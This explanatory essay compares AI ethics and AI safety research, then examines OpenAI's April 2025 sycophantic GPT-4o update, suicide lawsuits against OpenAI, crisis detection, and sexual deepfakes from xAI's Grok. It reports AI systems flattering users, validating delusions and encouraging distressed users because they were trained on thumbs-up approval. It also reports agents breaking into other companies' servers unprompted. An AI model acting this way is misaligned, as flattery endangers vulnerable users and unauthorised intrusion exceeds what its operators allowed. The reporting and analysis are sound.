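Many people in AI ethics argue that the focus on catastrophe distracts from harm that is already happening. Talent, money and public attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing a hypothetical disaster can't help people whom AI has already hurt. For example, a health algorithm in real use referred too few Black patients for care. Roytburg and Miller call the result of this focus "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until someone has dealt with future risks.

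When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That reasoning would put extinction ahead of any present harm, however bad, for as long as extinction remained possible. Nobody can show that the risk is zero, so other problems might have to wait forever. AI companies also benefit from the argument, as Transformer notes, because they can present themselves as the responsible people who must build a dangerous technology before somebody worse does.

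Silva and Oduro add that people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Harm to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition builds up over many years, and they argue that the total is catastrophic even though no single case looks like a disaster. In their view, whether researchers call a harm "bias" or "catastrophe" depends more on who is harmed than on how severe the harm is. They also follow Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics. That history may explain some of the field's blind spots, but it can't settle whether powerful AI is dangerous.

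People on the other side can point to what AI now does. In 2020 a language model could do little more than write a convincing paragraph, so it made sense to worry mainly about what it wrote. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. If systems become more dangerous, research priorities should change and more people should work on controlling them. A biased algorithm can do terrible damage, but its owner can withdraw it and a court can compensate its victims. Nobody could do either after losing control of a system more capable than people. A catastrophe would also kill the people whom ethics researchers are trying to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has called the prospect of smarter machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

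The disagreement depends partly on whether the two fields compete for the same resources. In research, the evidence that they do is weak. Ethics papers increased in number and share while safety papers multiplied, although ethics might have grown faster if fewer students had chosen safety. Donors motivated by fear of extinction might not otherwise have funded fairness research. Competition is more likely over attention and official priorities, which are more limited. The British government, for example, kept its AI institute's alignment research and dropped its work on bias. Frontier frameworks may have a similar effect, because a company has a limited number of people who can test a model in the weeks before a launch.

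More capable AI justifies more safety research, probably much more than existed in 2020, but it also makes the ethics problems bigger. A model good enough to screen job applicants or advise patients will make many more decisions about people than a model that can only write paragraphs. Growing capabilities are therefore a poor reason to leave discrimination out of the tests.

### Advice that engineers can use

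Some engineers counter that calls for justice give them nothing specific to change, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. If a paper concludes that a hiring tool reflects centuries of inequality, an engineer may agree and still not know what to do about it. On this view, time spent on such papers won't protect anyone, while safety research at least produces methods that people can try.

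This is true of some ethics research, but much of it is practical. More than two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's study use automated measurements, and nearly a thousand are about privacy, which includes techniques for training a model without exposing people's data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 3,550 papers and found ethics researchers working on fairness measures, audits, and ways for people to challenge a machine's decisions about them, all of which an engineer can build.

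Engineers also depend on definitions of harm that they can't produce themselves. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that the researcher's own work assumed somebody else had done it. Another complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100, declare it the measure of goodness and train every model to score well on it. Finding out what harms people usually involves talking to them, which ethics researchers do about ten times as often.

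Some good advice isn't meant for engineers. If the right conclusion is that a police force should not buy a facial recognition system, the police chief needs to hear it. The scoping argument is fair when a paper claims to help engineers and doesn't, but it shouldn't become a rule that only problems with a technical solution count.

### Working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields deal with each other. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, work alongside it without really interacting, or look for common ground while being open about remaining disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, which they call "critical bridging". Working side by side is the most comfortable arrangement, and it resembles the division of labour in Abbott's list of settlements, with ethics taking fairness and safety taking alignment. But it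 leaves nobody responsible for problems that belong to both.

They suggest starting with shared problems instead of trying to merge the communities or their values. Researchers in both fields already study how to explain a model's decisions, why benchmarks mislead, how to govern AI across borders, and how to stop malicious use. Safety abstracts have also become more similar to ethics abstracts over time. That could mean the fields are converging, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may instead be making all papers sound alike.

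Safety and ethics researchers might both study the same content filter. A safety researcher measures how often attackers get harmful requests past it, and makes it stricter until few succeed. An ethics researcher finds that the stricter version blocks more harmless messages written in African American English. If they publish at different conferences, each can report progress while the other's problem grows. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test for both problems at once, so that a developer can't improve one score without seeing the effect on the other. They would also like ethics researchers to use interpretability tools in their audits, and safety researchers to borrow methods for involving the public when deciding which human values a model should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that such methods are almost completely absent from safety research.

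Shared work raises the question of who is in charge. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety "on safety's existing terms". This could mean adding one racial bias score to a long list of tests while safety researchers continue to decide what counts as harm. Abbott would call this arrangement subordination. Bo and colleagues warn of a similar practice, "human-washing", in which researchers add a quick study of people to make a technical result look more valid.

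Experience gives some support to these worries. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference meant to unite the fields, and Bo and colleagues' interviewees were glad it exists. But one thought it still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions and mixed review panels, which would help people meet but wouldn't pay for a $300,000 study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding out of their analysis but acknowledge that it may be one of the main causes of the hostility. A donor could change the incentives fairly easily by paying safety researchers to test their methods on the people those methods affect and requiring that ethics researchers help design the study. Companies could do the same with their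 frameworks. If a filter had to stay within limits on both wrongly blocked messages and successful attacks, the people who know how to measure wrongful blocking would have a say in the launch.

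## Two harms with several claimants: chatbot users in distress and sexual deepfakes

A chatbot can encourage a suicidal user, and an image generator can make a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image of a real person, without that person's consent. Neither harm clearly belongs to one of the three occupations. Trust and safety teams mostly look for attackers, and a user in distress isn't attacking anyone. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake usually is, but with a tool that an AI company built. Outsiders know more about how companies handled users in distress, because OpenAI published an account of one of its mistakes, its employees talked to reporters, and many families have sued.

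### The flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a word Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval. A sycophantic chatbot praises a bad business plan, but it may also agree with a delusion or encourage someone who is angry.

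OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training went wrong. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If someone asks whether to quit their job tonight, encouraging them may well get more thumbs up than asking about their savings. OpenAI concluded that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

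Some staff had noticed the problem before the launch. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When OpenAI tried several candidate versions on small groups of users, people preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then talked to that version and thought it was too eager to validate people and keep them chatting. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company knew of the testers' doubts and launched the model because users liked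 it.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Testers who disliked the model's manner could not point to a rule, as they could have if it had failed a weapons test. They had only their opinion to set against figures showing that users enjoyed it.

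The release finished on Friday 25 April, and users mocked it immediately. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version. But that version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, more or less admitted this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A milder form of the problem therefore remained for months. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

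### Who had seen the problem earlier

OpenAI's staff began arguing about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Replika, an app that lets people create AI companions, ran on OpenAI's technology, and some of its users said they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide and found it sometimes gave disturbing answers. She and others thought supplying Replika was risky. Colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. This is a serious argument, since many people get comfort from these apps and come to no harm.

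OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to ChatGPT's users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In 2024 a more humanlike voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected people's emotional wellbeing. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes, which was awkward for a company that counted how often people came back. The finding doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unhappy people may simply use a chatbot more.

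In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI already had an investigations team, whose job resembled trust and safety work at a social network. It searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

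### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In their complaint, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame. In its court filing, the company cites messages in which Adam said he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and been ignored, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

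OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages in the conversations as self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reported. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family argue that these systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. This seems to conflict with the finding that the company was not looking for distress, but both could be true if software labelled the messages and nobody had the job of acting on the labels.

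The family also criticised OpenAI's written instructions for its models. Two months before Adam's death, the company introduced a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm, although another passage still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it. TIME reports that his use of the chatbot then rose from a few dozen chats a day to a few hundred. The timing alone can't show that the list had any effect, because OpenAI also released the more flattering March version during those weeks.

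On the day the lawsuit became public, OpenAI promised easier access to help in a crisis and stronger safeguards in long conversations, where it admitted they could "degrade". A week later it published a plan for the next 120 days, described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a slower model that followed safety guidelines more consistently, and more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health. OpenAI also introduced parental controls and alerts to parents if it thought their teenager might be in distress.

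Some of this work began before the lawsuit. Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, had told colleagues in June what his team was doing for vulnerable users, and GPT-5, which flattered people less than GPT-4o, came out earlier in August. But the lawsuit probably made OpenAI move faster, and the parental controls in particular look like a response to it.

### How many people are affected

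OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week and the second about 560,000. These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any service with so many users will have some who are suicidal, however well designed it is.

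Something this rare is difficult to detect. Suppose 150 out of 100,000 users are planning suicide, and software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 1,000 people who are not at risk along with the 150 who are. That is acceptable if the response is to show a helpline number, but much less so if the company contacts a parent or the police. Someone therefore has to decide how sure the company must be before it takes each step. Trust and safety investigators have for years made similar decisions about uncertain reports of abuse.

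OpenAI estimated that an updated GPT-5 broke its guidelines for these conversations 65% to 80% less often than the version released in August. Clinicians who compared answers in especially hard conversations found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. GPT-4o was older and supposedly worse than the August version, so one would expect the clinicians to have found the larger improvement. The gap may exist because the conversations differed, but OpenAI's own measures could also have overstated the progress. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no exact standard for a good answer.

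Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This was probably the month's most important change for the division of labour, because it brought research that had been separate in April into the launch process.

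### Flattery, crisis policy or product design

People described these conversations in at least three ways, much as three specialists would describe the chatbot's bad advice to a user with epilepsy. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". This alignment diagnosis explains well how one chatbot could encourage very different delusions in people who had never met, but it is little help in deciding what a company should do once it knows that a particular user is in danger.

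Crisis policy covers that decision, including what the chatbot may say about suicide, when it should offer a helpline and whom the company should tell. This is close to traditional trust and safety work, and the 377 labelled messages in the Raine case look like a failure of it. A more recent dispute concerns the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring an account to the authorities and that public relations officials, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overruled it. OpenAI disputes this. If the allegation is true, a team had taken responsibility for the harm by recognising the danger and recommending a response, but another department had the authority to refuse.

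The Raines' complaint is mainly about product design. It describes a chatbot that presented itself as the only confidant who understood their son. A responsible AI reviewer would ask before launch how a humanlike tone, a memory of past chats and conversations that never have to end might affect a lonely 16-year-old.

OpenAI has used treatments from all three occupations. It retrained the model, set up alerts for parents and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

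OpenAI also brought in clinicians, whose claim to treat distress is much older than those of the other occupations. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the chatbot's replies or advised on the company's approach. Their judgement now helps define a good answer, which gives them some of the intellectual control that Abbott describes. But OpenAI decides how to use their answers in training and when to release a model, so their role is still mostly advisory.

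Andrea Vallone's career shows how similar these jobs have become. Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and led its research on how models should respond to users who are emotionally dependent or struggling with their mental health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Vallone then joined Anthropic to work under Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

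Social networks use policies to decide which posts to remove, and chatbot companies also use them to decide which answers to reward in training. OpenAI, for example, writes detailed guides to sensitive conversations and uses them to train and then test its models. The people who decide how a chatbot should answer someone in despair therefore work on the same problem as the people who train it to do so, and it makes sense to put them in the same team. One person's move suggests that an alignment team now sees distressed users as part of its job and that experience of writing policy can get someone hired there, but it doesn't show that alignment has taken over crisis policy.

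### The courts in late 2026

By December 2026 a single judge in San Francisco, Ethan Schulman, was overseeing 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They include the Raine case, and most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), so the litigation is still far from finished.

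Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, so strict product liability would not apply. The families say the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a product defect. The answer could also affect who gets work inside AI companies. If ChatGPT is a product, a company will want proof that somebody reviewed its design for foreseeable harms, which is what responsible AI staff do. If it is a service, the argument will probably be more about whether the company responded reasonably when a user was in trouble, and crisis procedures will matter more.

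One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. The court has not tested this claim. The conversations took place months after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, so the case will be partly about whether those safeguards worked.

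State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions, bad tax advice, the collection of children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. They describe sycophancy as a way of making users dependent, much as earlier lawsuits described social media features. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

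Inside a company, perhaps five different teams would handle these subjects. A claim that the company misled the public covers them all, because the company advertised one product and called it safe. If the states win, a company will struggle to defend itself by showing that each team did its job properly.

### Sexual deepfakes

Trust and safety teams have handled sexual images of children for decades, and the law is unusually clear. By 2023 such images were illegal in all but ten countries, according to Kelley and colleagues, although definitions differ. Platforms' shared lists of digital fingerprints worked because abusers passed around the same pictures, perhaps several hundred thousand. An image generator makes a new picture each time, so its fingerprint isn't on any list.

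The number of images is also a problem. In 2023 the American clearinghouse for these reports received a million in a single day because one meme had gone viral, and it coped only because software could group the copies. A million different AI images would be harder to group, and investigators would have to work out which of them, if any, showed real children who needed rescuing.

Platforms handle sexual images of adults through a different system. Specialists usually treat explicit pictures shared without consent as harassment, which platforms find through classifiers and user complaints. A fake image of a 17-year-old may therefore trigger a report to the authorities, while an almost identical image of a 19-year-old may get no response until someone complains, and the victim may not know it exists.

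All of these methods start after someone has made the image. The people who build the generator can act earlier, for example by making it refuse to undress anyone in a photograph. An alignment researcher might not see a fault in a model that undresses people on request, since it is doing what its user asked. A responsible AI reviewer would be more likely to ask about the person in the photograph, who is not a user. Stricter filters can also block harmless pictures, as Microsoft found when it limited images of children, so product teams have a reason to resist them. Most frontier safety frameworks don't help because they concern catastrophic risks.

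When a company owns both an image generator and a social network, the same executives control how people make images and how they spread. This is the case at Elon Musk's companies, which run xAI's chatbot Grok and the network X. Musk cut nearly a third of X's trust and safety team in 2022. Even a larger moderation team could not have stopped Grok from producing an image, because only the people in charge of Grok could do that.

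Four people have sued xAI over deepfakes, and the company has asked a court to halt the case. One question is whether people are bound by new terms of service that they clicked through. Courts are "inconsistent" on this, an expert told KQED. The judge refused xAI's request to overturn an order that lets the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. The ruling matters to deepfake victims generally, because suing under their own names could lead more people to look for the images. Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, thinks competitors will take notice if the plaintiffs force xAI to change its practices.

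Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added it through the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They were thus willing to act quickly on this harm while giving companies more time to address discrimination in hiring software.

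A company that still sells a banned app can't comply by documenting its process well, which makes a ban different from the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act requires. An app advertised as a way to undress people is easy to identify, but a general image generator that produces such images in response to a cleverly worded request is a harder case. Its maker will still need people who try such requests before launch and people who deal with the images that get through.

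### What made companies act

| Trigger | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal warning, 2020 | A researcher found disturbing answers to questions about suicide and eating disorders | OpenAI and Replika eventually parted, and OpenAI banned adult content in developers' apps |
| Internal warning, April 2025 | Testers thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong | OpenAI launched it anyway |
| Public ridicule, April 2025 | Users posted examples of absurd flattery | OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days |
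| Lawsuit, August 2025 | The Raine family sued | OpenAI promised changes the same day and published a plan within a week |
| Existing law | Companies had legal duties over child exploitation material | OpenAI's investigators were already looking for it |
| New law, December 2026 | The EU banned nudification apps | Too recent to judge |

Internal warnings had the weakest effect, at least once ChatGPT was a large business. A warning in 2020 contributed to the loss of one customer, but a similar warning failed in 2025, when heeding it would have delayed a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Press reports of users' troubling conversations also helped OpenAI connect the emails, the flattering update and the results of the study with MIT.

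Boundaries between teams do explain some of the neglect. OpenAI's launch tests concentrated on malicious users, its investigators' list of harms did not include distress, and its researchers on emotional reliance had no part in the launch decision. Someone who was slowly losing touch with reality could therefore go unnoticed. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy suggests that a company can avoid at least one of these gaps if its alignment researchers take an interest, although Anthropic also had far fewer consumers to please.

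Commercial pressure explains more. The Model Behavior team's doubts reached the people making the decision, who preferred the figures on what users liked. OpenAI then went back to a version that was still too flattering, because it was better at coding. The pressure continued after the company had filled most of the gaps with better tests, a safer model and advice from clinicians. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

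OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people come back to a chatbot because it is useful. This is true of most users, and some had complained that GPT-5 was cold. But a measure of daily use can't distinguish someone who returns for homework help from someone who has stopped talking to their friends. Reorganising the safety teams would not fix this, because OpenAI would still have to count the second kind of return as a failure when it decides which model to launch.

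A gap between teams is an even less likely explanation for sexual deepfakes. Specialists already knew about the harm, and sexual images of children were illegal almost everywhere before image generators existed. A company that releases a generator without strong limits on sexual images of real people has probably chosen how much blocking it will accept. The xAI case could help test this if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see the company's internal messages.
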